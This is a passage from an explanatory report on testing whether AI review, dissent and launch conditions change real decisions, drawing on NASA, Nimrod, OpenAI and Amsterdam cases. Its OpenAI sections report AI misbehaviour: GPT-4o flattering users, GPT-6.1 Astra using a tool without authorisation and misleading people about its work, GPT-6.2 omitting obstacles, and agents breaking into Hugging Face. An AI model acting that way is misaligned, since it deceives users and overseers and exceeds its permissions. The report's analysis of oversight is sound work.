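After Columbia, NASA added a process for dissent to its rules for spaceflight projects. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway, or raise a formal dissent if the matter is important enough for senior managers to review. If there is time, the two sides then write a joint document that gives the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take the dispute to the next level of management, and it can go as far as NASA's administrator. The joint document is useful to an assessor because neither side can easily caricature the other.

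One of NASA's best-known recorded objections came in June 2006, before the procedure took its current form. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor also thought the crew could shelter there, so they put their objections on record but didn't fight the decision further. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

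The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but the case has everything an assessor looks for in a challenge, including an override by a named person who gave reasons. It is weaker evidence that the dissent procedure works for everyone, because Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior engineers at NASA, and a single flight can't show how often junior staff use the procedure or how many keep quiet. An assessor should ask how many formal dissents there have been in recent years, who raised them and what those people are doing now.

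### Appointed and sincere dissenters

An organisation that rarely hears objections may appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees.

Nemeth and colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The other participants knew that the first advocate privately held the assigned view and that the second held a different one, but they didn't know what the third believed. The study measured how many solutions people produced and how good these were. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. This is surprising for the advocate who believed the assigned view, and it suggests that playing a role weakens an argument even when the speaker means it.

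An earlier study found that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others also favoured a low payment. In some groups another person, B, argued for a high payment, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The researchers had programmed all the arguments in advance, and B's were identical in both versions, so better arguments can't explain any difference in their effect.

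In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue properly with someone who is pretending. She also said that even a dissenter who is wrong can free other people to disagree, because a majority gets much of its power from being unanimous.

Appointed critics may still be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate opposing positions, but took longer to finish their plans. The study compared two kinds of assigned dissent, so its result doesn't contradict the finding about sincere dissenters.

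None of these experiments involved colleagues with careers at stake. An appointed critic can also become a sincere one. For example, a security tester who is assigned to break into a system and succeeds has a real reason to worry. An assessor can ask appointed challengers in private whether they would have launched the system themselves. The assessor should also find out whether anyone in the organisation sincerely opposed the launch and, if so, whether that person attended the review meeting.

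### The Nimrod safety case

An adviser can be formally independent and still raise no challenge. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review for the British government. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct.

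The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on it for a Ministry of Defence project team, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". But when its representatives presented the work at a meeting in 2004, they gave the impression that it was complete.

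QinetiQ was supposed to catch this. Haddon-Cave found that the company never clarified its role, sent someone to the meeting without an adequate briefing, and asked no searching questions there. It later supported the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports. Someone with no knowledge of aircraft engineering could have exposed the gap by asking how many hazards were still open.

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. A safety case is meant to put the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe. But many of the people involved in the Nimrod's safety case seem to have assumed its conclusion and treated the document as paperwork.

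The case supports the bank regulators' view that rigour matters more than structure. QinetiQ was a separate company whose role was described as independent, so an assessor who looked only at the organisation chart would have been satisfied. The assessor should test such an endorsement by asking for the adviser's annotated copies of the reports, the hours it spent reading, and the questions it sent back, which an adviser who has done the work will have readily available.

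### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, even though some of its own testers were uneasy about it. The company published its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week later. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

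Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the company's experts who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch because of the positive signals from users.

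The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

The testers' unease was a weak challenge at the start. No hands-on tester had explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process had no test for it. Someone could have turned the testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" into a testable claim, such as that the new version praised bad ideas more often than the old one. Comparing the two versions in a few hundred paired conversations might have settled the question within days.

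The answer to the testers was weaker still, because the user trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Its trials look at the same kind of rating. A good trial result would therefore be expected whether the testers were right or wrong, so it was only weak evidence against them.

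OpenAI had in effect put the burden of proof on the testers. One argument for this is that a company that stopped for every vague feeling would launch very little. The testers' unease may also look wiser in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and doesn't say how often testers were uneasy about the others. An assessor inside the company could count how often testers were uneasy and how many of those cases ended badly.

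OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and improve its other tests and trials.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
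- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in late July that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also listed who had approved the update as an open question. In August 2025, OpenAI included sycophancy results in its published safety documentation for GPT-5, so it was running such tests by then. That doesn't show that a bad result or an uneasy tester could now stop a launch. The best evidence would be a later case in which OpenAI delayed a launch after testers objected, even though the numbers looked good.

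### An exercise with planted flaws

An assessor who can't find such a case can create one with a planted-flaw exercise, which involves putting known faults into the review material and tracking what happens to each. The faults might include a test set that contains training data, a missing result for one group of patients, or a contract clause that lets the supplier change the model without notice. Two independent experts should agree beforehand that each fault calls for a response. Otherwise the decision-maker can fairly dismiss a fault as too minor to act on.

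Suppose the assessor plants ten flaws. The reviewers notice eight, put six to the decision-maker, and the decision-maker acts on three.

| Stage | Flaws remaining | Lost at this stage | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 10 | – | – |
| Noticed by reviewers | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Put to the decision-maker | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Acted on | 3 | 3 | 50% |

In this example, training the reviewers to notice more flaws would raise the overall score of 30% the least. If they noticed all ten flaws and the later shares stayed the same, the expected number acted on would rise from three to 3.75. It would rise to four if they passed on everything they noticed, and to six if the decision-maker acted on everything received.

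To separate the stages, the assessor has to collect the reviewers' notes before they meet. Without the notes, a flaw that nobody saw looks the same as one that somebody saw but didn't mention. The assessor should also read the decision-maker's reasons for leaving the three flaws alone, because rejecting a concern with a reason is different from not responding to it.

The exercise can also give a rough estimate of how many real flaws the reviewers missed. If they found 12 real flaws and 80% of the planted ones, there are about 15 real flaws in total, so they missed about three. They missed more than that if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

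Experiments on scientific peer review suggest that expert reviewers can miss many serious errors. In a 2008 study by Schroter and colleagues, about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers that each contained nine deliberately inserted major errors. On average, they found about three of the nine, and short training helped only slightly. The reviewers worked alone and had no access to the authors or the data, so a committee that can question an AI system's builders ought to do better.

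Ten flaws are too few for firm conclusions. If three of the ten are acted on, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 7% to 65%. Comparing stages is no easier, since three out of six is compatible with a rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. If 12 of 40 flaws are acted on, the interval narrows to about 17% to 47%. The true uncertainty is larger if all the flaws go to one committee in one file, because a reviewer who finds two odd errors will start looking for more. It is better to spread the flaws over several files and months, and to report counts rather than a percentage.

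Such exercises deceive people who are trying to do their jobs, so the organisation should tell staff in advance that it runs them, but not when. It should use the results to assess the review process and keep them out of staff appraisals. If a reviewer had ten minutes to read a 60-page file and missed a flaw, the problem is the schedule. Soon after the exercise, the assessor should tell everyone involved what the flaws were and what happened to them. Reviewers should also have a standing rule to treat every flaw as real until told otherwise, or they may start to dismiss real ones as tests.

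The greatest danger is that a planted flaw reaches users. The assessor should plant flaws only in copies of documents or in a test version of the system that nobody can release. A senior person outside the product team should hold a sealed list of the flaws and have the power to halt the exercise at once. The assessor should reveal the flaws after the decision-maker has decided but before anyone acts on the decision, then check off each flaw as staff remove it. Because people copy text between documents, someone also has to search for each planted error in later drafts, slides and anything on its way to a customer or regulator.

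## Testing whether review changed the decision

In the planted-flaw example, the decision-maker acted on three of the ten flaws, but that could mean anything from adding a line to the user guide to stopping the launch. In the third test, the assessor measures how much a real decision changed and then asks whether the review caused the change.

### A scale of change

The examples below return to the hypothetical sepsis model, which missed 24 of 50 children. Suppose the team proposed to launch it on every ward on 1 March.

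| Level | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The model goes live on every ward on 1 March |
| Wording | A description or warning | The user guide says accuracy "may vary with age" |
| Added monitoring | What the hospital measures after launch | The team counts missed cases in children every month |
| Binding condition | Something that must be true for the approval to hold | A nurse screens every child separately, whatever the model shows |
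| Narrower use | Who uses the system, where or for what | The model runs on adult wards only |
| Delay | The launch date | The launch waits for a new test on 300 children |
| Stop | Whether the launch happens | The hospital drops the model |

The levels are ordered roughly by how much the proposer gives up, from least to most, but a two-day delay can be a smaller sacrifice than losing half the intended users. The assessor should therefore record the size of each change in days, users or money. One decision can also change at several levels, for example if the hospital excludes children and rewrites the guide.

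A change can also be real but too small to address the finding. With monitoring, the hospital learns about missed cases only after they happen. If 20 children with sepsis arrive each month, the model will miss about ten of them before the team writes its first report.

### Comparing the proposal with the launch

To place a decision on the scale, the assessor needs the proposal from before any reviewer commented on it. The version in the committee's file may already reflect reviewers' comments, because teams often revise a draft after talking informally with a reviewer. The assessor can look for an earlier version in the document's version history, the first project ticket or the original budget request. The assessor then compares the purpose, users, data, safeguards and launch date in that version with those of the system that went live.

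Some teams propose more than they want because they expect to bargain. A team might propose using the system in every ward, "concede" the children's wards under pressure, and end up with the launch it had planned. The file would then record the result as narrower use, two levels below a stop. This can be detected by checking plans made before the review. If the hospital had bought licences and booked training only for the adult wards, the reviewers did not change the decision.

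The committee's conditions need a separate check, because the decision letter doesn't show whether the team met them. Suppose the letter requires five safeguards, but only three are in place for the first patients at launch. The team adds a fourth three weeks later and never starts on the fifth.

For each condition, the assessor should look for evidence dated before launch from someone other than the proposer. If the hospital excluded children, for example, the assessor can load the launch-day settings into a test copy, enter a record for an invented ten-year-old and see whether the model stays off. A condition such as "The team will consider further work on younger patients" has no deadline, and no result would breach it, so it counts as a change at the level of wording. The next test covers whether a condition lasts after another team or a customer takes over.

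### Whether the review caused the change

If a launch slips by two months after reviewers object, the cause may be the objection or a late supplier. Four checks help to tell these apart.

Timing can rule out some explanations. If the change already appears in a draft from before the reviewers reported their finding, the team wasn't responding to that finding, though it may have anticipated it. A change soon afterwards fits with influence but doesn't prove it, since other events in the same weeks may have caused the change. A change that was hard to make and came after the team had committed to its decision is stronger evidence than an easy one made before.

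The assessor should then read the reasons people recorded at the time, such as an email in which the decision-maker writes "we can't launch with this result for children." Later interviews and public statements are less reliable because reviewers may remember their part as larger than it was, and managers may prefer to attribute a delay to safety concerns when it came from poor planning.

Next, the assessor lists other possible causes of the change, such as a budget cut, a regulator's letter, bad press or a technical failure, and works out what evidence each would have left. For example, if a late supplier caused a delay, other projects that depend on that supplier should have been delayed too.

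Finally, the assessor compares proposals that reviewers objected to with similar ones that drew no objection. Suppose 12 of 20 proposals with an objection launched late (60%), as did 12 of 30 without one (40%). At the 40% rate, eight of the 20 would have been late anyway, so the objections might account for about four of the 12 delays. But with so few cases, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 28 points either way, so chance alone could explain it. Reviewers also tend to object to weaker proposals, which are more likely to run late for other reasons. Matching proposals by size, risk and supplier makes the comparison fairer.

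After these checks, there can still be two causes that were each enough to produce the decision. If the reviewers and the investors could each have stopped a product alone, removing either group wouldn't change the outcome, and a strict reading of the checks would credit neither. The assessor should report that the case can't show whether review changed the decision, and look for a case in which only the reviewers objected.

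### Why approval rates mislead

Boards often ask what share of proposals the reviewers approved. Three imaginary committees show how little the answer tells them.

| | Committee A | Committee B | Committee C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Changed substantially because of reviewers | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 10, all of which had already lost their funding |
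| Approval rate | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Decisions the review changed | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Committee C looks the strictest but had no influence. Committee A changed nearly a third of what it reviewed, but it has the same approval rate as a committee that changed nothing.

A real example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics have called a rubber stamp. It decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents, and it usually hears only the government's side. According to the Justice Department's annual report to Congress, the government made 1,789 applications in 2012 that included electronic surveillance. The government withdrew one, and the court denied none and modified the proposed order in 40 cases, or about 2%.

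Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, answered in 2013 letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the annual figures count only final applications. The government normally submits a draft about a week earlier, and the court's lawyers question it. The government then changes many applications or never submits them in final form, often after learning that a judge would not approve them. The court began counting these effects and found that, from July to September 2013, its inquiry or action led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the authority it received.

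The two figures cover different periods and different sets of matters, so they can't be used to calculate exactly what share of the court's influence the annual report missed. The 24.4% also combines changes to wording with changes to the surveillance itself. A judge who makes the government correct a fact in its application may leave the surveillance unchanged, which would be a change of wording on the scale above. Walton gave no breakdown, and the court was counting its own influence while it faced heavy public criticism. Still, his letters show why an assessor should start counting at the first draft and include withdrawn proposals.

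US prosecutors assess a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and on what terms, and they ask about particular cases instead of rates. The September 2024 version of *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, from the Justice Department's Criminal Division, has them ask how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, and whether it stopped, modified or more closely examined any deals as a result.

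These questions also work for AI review. If a company can't name a single case in five years, that is fairly clear evidence that its review has little influence. A company that can name one will naturally choose its best example, which may be old. The assessor should therefore ask when it happened, what the company gave up to make the change, and for the documents from before and after, then check whether the random sample contains anything similar. The assessor should also ask for the most serious concern that didn't change a decision.

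### Influence before there is a proposal

Some of the most effective objections leave nothing to compare, because people drop the idea before anyone writes it up.

In 2024, some OpenAI employees and executives suggested a range of products related to pornography. Others objected that the company was already struggling to keep its existing services safe, especially for users' mental health, and the ideas "fizzled", according to a Wall Street Journal report also published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. An assessor who sampled launches, or even formal proposals, could easily have missed this episode.

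In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) watched people make such choices in an exercise. They recruited 15 practitioners in design, data science, engineering and business and divided them into four teams. The invitation did not mention ethics. The participants played colleagues at a fictional education company and considered six ideas for AI products. Each person first rated an idea alone on 15 questions about its value, feasibility, cost and possible harms. The team then placed the idea on a chart of risk against benefit.

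All four teams rated the same two ideas as high risk and low benefit. One was a system to grade teachers from classroom video, test scores and student evaluations, and the other was a system to detect cheating by watching students' faces and eye movements during exams. The teams expected school administrators to benefit from the teacher system, but decided the harm to teachers outweighed the money. They also doubted either system would work, so ethics wasn't the only reason for the ratings. Participants often tried to rescue an idea by changing it. One suggested that an essay-grading system could show teachers example essays for comparison instead of assigning scores.

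The exercise shows that a mixed team can reject an idea partly on ethical grounds within minutes, but no real product was at stake. The researchers wrote all six ideas, drew on a database of AI incidents for the risky ones, and put questions about harm on the rating sheet. In their real jobs, most participants had no say in which new products their organisations pursued. The few who did have a say described board members or investors overriding "final" decisions in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas. An objection raised early can therefore be quietly dropped later.

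Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review tries to intervene in real projects while researchers can still redesign them. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines comments, sometimes over several rounds. The researchers receive the money only after they complete this process, so the panel has some control over their funding.

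In a 2021 PNAS article, Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review with an AI grant programme. Of the researchers who responded, 58% (about 15 of 26) felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects to the review.

This is encouraging for a review that rarely needs to refuse anyone. But the figure measures what researchers felt, and "influenced" could cover anything from an extra paragraph to a new study population. Researchers may give generous answers to colleagues who built the review and are now evaluating it, or forget that they had already planned the change. There was also no comparison group of researchers who wrote about risks without a panel. Someone with access could compare the first application with the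 later study plan and rate each difference on the scale of change.

In a company, the assessor can ask designers separately which ideas they dropped in the past year and why, then look for messages or closed tickets from the time that support their answers. If several people independently mention the same idea and the same objection, review probably influenced the design before it was formally reviewed. If nobody can remember dropping an idea, it is less likely that every proposal was approved unchanged because designers had anticipated the reviewers' objections.

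### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI returned to the idea of erotic chat in October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he announced it without warning his staff, only hours after OpenAI had introduced its council of advisers on well-being.

| Date | What happened | Reasons given |
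|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announces the feature | Treat adults like adults |
| January 2026 | OpenAI tells its advisers it is going ahead, and they object unanimously | Emotional dependence; access by minors |
| Early March | OpenAI postpones the launch but still plans one | Other products come first; also internal concerns and technical problems, according to insiders |
| Late March | OpenAI shelves the feature indefinitely | More research needed; staff and investors had also objected |
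| September | No launch date, and ChatGPT still restricts erotica | None reported |

The advisers had expressed strong reservations before the January meeting, so OpenAI knew they were worried when it decided to proceed. At the meeting they were furious, according to Hindustan Times, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". If the assessment had stopped in February, the advisers would have been scored as having no influence.

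OpenAI then delayed the feature and, in effect, stopped it. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives the reasons as of late March. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Staff worried about unhealthy attachments and minors, and investors saw a large risk for a small gain. The company also found it hard to train models on material it had taught them to avoid. By September the feature still had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

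The advisers could have had some influence, since the first delay came about two months after they objected, and their arguments reappear almost unchanged among the reasons for shelving the feature. But the reports credit the pushback to staff and investors, not the advisers. Staff had their own evidence that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, the system would let in about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the system performs similarly to others in the industry and will never be foolproof.

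There is also a strong rival explanation. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, describes the decision as part of a shift towards business products and away from what OpenAI called "side quests". Less than a week earlier, the company had scrapped its video app Sora, giving the same reason. The advisers' objections to erotic chat had no bearing on Sora, so if the new strategy was enough to end Sora, it may have been enough to end adult mode. Lawsuits over users' suicides and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images had also made the feature riskier for OpenAI to launch.

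Thubron also reports that one executive who opposed the feature, Ryan Beiermeister, later lost her job. OpenAI says it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, not because of her opposition. She denies the allegation.

The published accounts don't describe the plan as it stood before reviewers commented, so an assessor can't credit them with limiting it to text, without erotic images, voice or video. On the available evidence, internal objections probably contributed to the stop, but the council's own contribution is unproven. Minutes showing that executives discussed the January meeting when they postponed the launch would considerably strengthen the case for the council's influence.

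### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do long tasks with less human help, in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company cancelled the release in late September because internal tests had raised safety concerns. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's required level for staying within its limits and permissions. During one task it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. It was also more inclined to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done.

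The outcome is the opposite of what happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released despite its testers' unease. But it doesn't quite prove that the company kept the promises it made after that update, because some of the safety measurements had also got worse this time, so nobody had to stop a launch based on an impression alone.

Where the decision belongs on the scale depends on whether the assessor is tracking the model or customers' wait for a better Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls that release scrapped. For customers, the decision was a delay, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. OpenAI also described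 its decision as a delay, to gain time to meet its safety criteria, in a document of 18 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally. Origo notes that OpenAI can train GPT-6.1 Astra's base further and that later models may come from that training. The published accounts don't establish whether employees kept using Astra itself, or whether GPT-6.2 descends from it. Internal use matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so from an internal test. Anthropic told the news site Axios in November that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk.

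OpenAI restricted internal work through separate decisions. Bloomberg reported that it paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The pause counts as a delay, and the internet cutoff as a binding condition. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs models run inside the company and stops dangerous ones. An assessor should score release, training and internal use separately, because a single entry of "stopped" would suggest that all work on the model had ended.

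There is a fairly good case that the tests led OpenAI to cancel the release. The reason OpenAI gave at the time was specific and matches the reported test results, and the decision carried a commercial cost in a close race with Anthropic. But other pressures may also help explain the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as part of a broader industry push to slow development until safety measures catch up. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after a summer of security incidents. These pressures may have made executives more willing to act on a bad test result, but the result would still have had real influence. An assessor inside the company could look for an earlier model that did equally badly in calmer months and see whether OpenAI released it.

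GPT-6.2, the successor to GPT-6.1, provides a partial comparison. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. That is close to one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, so the same standard could have blocked GPT-6.1 and allowed GPT-6.2. Or OpenAI may have relaxed the standard under pressure to release something. To tell which, an assessor would need the same test results for all three models, the threshold, and the date OpenAI set it.

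Outsiders lack that evidence. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but called for independent oversight and a way to determine how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported the halt, and said the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

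### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed closer checking for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed its history in an investigation published in June 2025.

Amsterdam had reason to be careful because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a risk model that used nationality had played a part. The city's developers left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. When an early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, the developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data until the gap largely closed.

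The strongest objections came from the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members questioned whether the city should use an algorithm to single out welfare applicants for suspicion at all, a concern that better training data could not resolve. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023.

In the pilot, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applicants for investigation than the ordinary process, but was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in late 2023.

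The outcome was a stop on the scale of change, and the checks suggest that the pilot was the main cause. The city had continued after the Council objected, but it stopped once it had the pilot's results, which it gave as its reason. The ordinary process handled the same kind of applications, which provided the comparison that the OpenAI cases lack. The main rival explanation is money, because a model that leads to more investigations without finding more errors is a poor purchase even for a city that doesn't care about bias. Fear of another benefits scandal may also have contributed.

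The Council's influence is harder to establish. Its opposition may have made officials more willing to run a limited trial and to take a bad result seriously. An assessor could look for evidence of this in drafts of the pilot plan and in officials' emails. But the decision to stop doesn't show that the city accepted the Council's argument. If the pilot had shown that the model was accurate and even-handed, the city would have had to decide whether to launch it over the Council's objection, which would have been a much better test of the Council's influence.

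## Testing whether findings and conditions hold across teams, suppliers and customers

Amsterdam built, tested and stopped Smart Check itself, so the people who learned of its faults could act on them. Many organisations buy their AI systems instead, and a condition that binds the supplier's engineers may have no effect on the customer's staff. The assessor's fourth test is whether findings and conditions still have an effect when a system passes to another team or company.

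### One condition and four handovers

Suppose a company built the hypothetical sepsis model and sells it to hospitals. The company's reviewers approved it on the condition that it be used only for adults until it passes a new test on 300 children.

The development team turns this into a ticket that reads "Add age filter". The engineer who writes the filter has to decide what happens when a record has no date of birth, and chooses to let the model run. The company's lawyers write "intended for adult patients" into the contract, which describes the product but doesn't prohibit any use. The hospital's IT staff switch the model on ward by ward and include the emergency department, where most but not all patients are adults. A year later, an update restores the default settings, which turns the age filter off.

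Nobody in this chain rejected the condition, but the model still ended up being used on children. To find where a condition weakened, the assessor can list its wording at each stage and ask the same four questions about every handover. The table gives answers that would have kept this condition in force.

| Handover | Who must be told | Who may inspect | Who may stop the system | What triggers a new review |
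|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers to developers | The engineer who writes the filter | A reviewer, who tests the filter | The supplier's release manager | Records in which the filter can't identify a child |
| Supplier to hospital | The clinical lead, before signing | The hospital or its own assessor | The hospital or the supplier | A new use, such as emergency care |
| IT staff to wards | The nurses and doctors who see the warnings | The clinical safety officer | The senior clinician on duty | A new ward or a changed setting |
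| Old version to new version | All of the above, before the update | The hospital, in a test copy | The hospital, by keeping the old version | Any change to the model, its data or its defaults |

The assessor should ask for a person's name in each cell. If nobody can supply one, the condition may lapse at that point.

Updates need particular attention because they recur. If the supplier updates the model every month and each update has a 5% chance of resetting the filter unnoticed, the chance of at least one unnoticed reset within a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Staff can catch a reset in minutes by re-entering the record of an invented ten-year-old after each update.

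Customers also have to report findings back up the supply chain. If a nurse notices that the model missed a child, the supplier and its other customers need to know.

### Why each party looks to the next

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, David Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on them. They built modules for others to combine into products, and tended to leave possible harms for the previous or next person in the chain to address. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the study as evidence that people take responsibility only for the components they control.

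The engineers had a point, since someone who writes a general speech-recognition module can't foresee every product that will contain it. A checklist that requires them to will get empty answers. Widder and Nafus suggest starting from what each person can see and from their relations with others in the chain. An assessor could ask the engineer what the next team needs to know, then ask that team whether it received that information.

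The developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) were committed to preventing harm but still left the main responsibility with their users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not know the risks they have taken on: suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not know that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when several companies' technologies work together. A duty to disclose helps with the first problem, but the other two call for testing, and risks from combined technologies may appear only in the customer's own setting.

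According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few companies along these supply chains keep good records, so it is hard to trace a failure to its source or find who could fix it. Each company can then plausibly blame another.

### Contract terms that carry the rights

A customer usually has only the rights that its contract or the law gives it. Six contract terms matter most for ensuring that findings and conditions continue to apply.

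| Term | What the customer should get | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and known limits | Results for each group the system will serve, and known faults, before signing | The hospital learns about the missed children from its own patients |
| Notice of changes | Notice of any change to the model, data or defaults, with time to test it | An update removes the age filter overnight |
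| Audit or testing rights | A test copy, the logs and permission to bring in an outside assessor | The hospital has to take the supplier's word |
| Incident notice with a deadline | Notice within, say, 72 hours, including of faults found at other customers | Each hospital discovers the same fault separately |
| Suspension | The right to switch the system off without penalty | The hospital keeps running a doubtful system because it would owe the fees anyway |
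| The same duties for subcontractors | Equivalent promises from every company whose model or data the supplier uses | The supplier truthfully says that nobody told it about the change |

How well these terms protect the customer depends on their exact wording. If the supplier must give notice of "material" changes but also decides what is material, it can treat a new default setting as routine and not report it. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident may not start for weeks if it runs from when the supplier "confirms" the incident. As with the power to stop a launch, the assessor should ask when the customer last used each right.

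Many buyers seem to depend heavily on suppliers. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 on a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals with predictive models, 79% used models from the company that supplied their patient record software, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run these checks, although hospitals that buy a model have more reason to test it because they know less about it.

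Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI outside the ordinary competitive process, for example through free trials or small purchases. As a result, the staff who would negotiate terms may never see the contract. Buyers who do negotiate can start from model clauses for AI contracts. A group of public purchasers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest.

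### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act turns several of these contractual rights into legal duties. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The table covers systems the Act classes as high-risk.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
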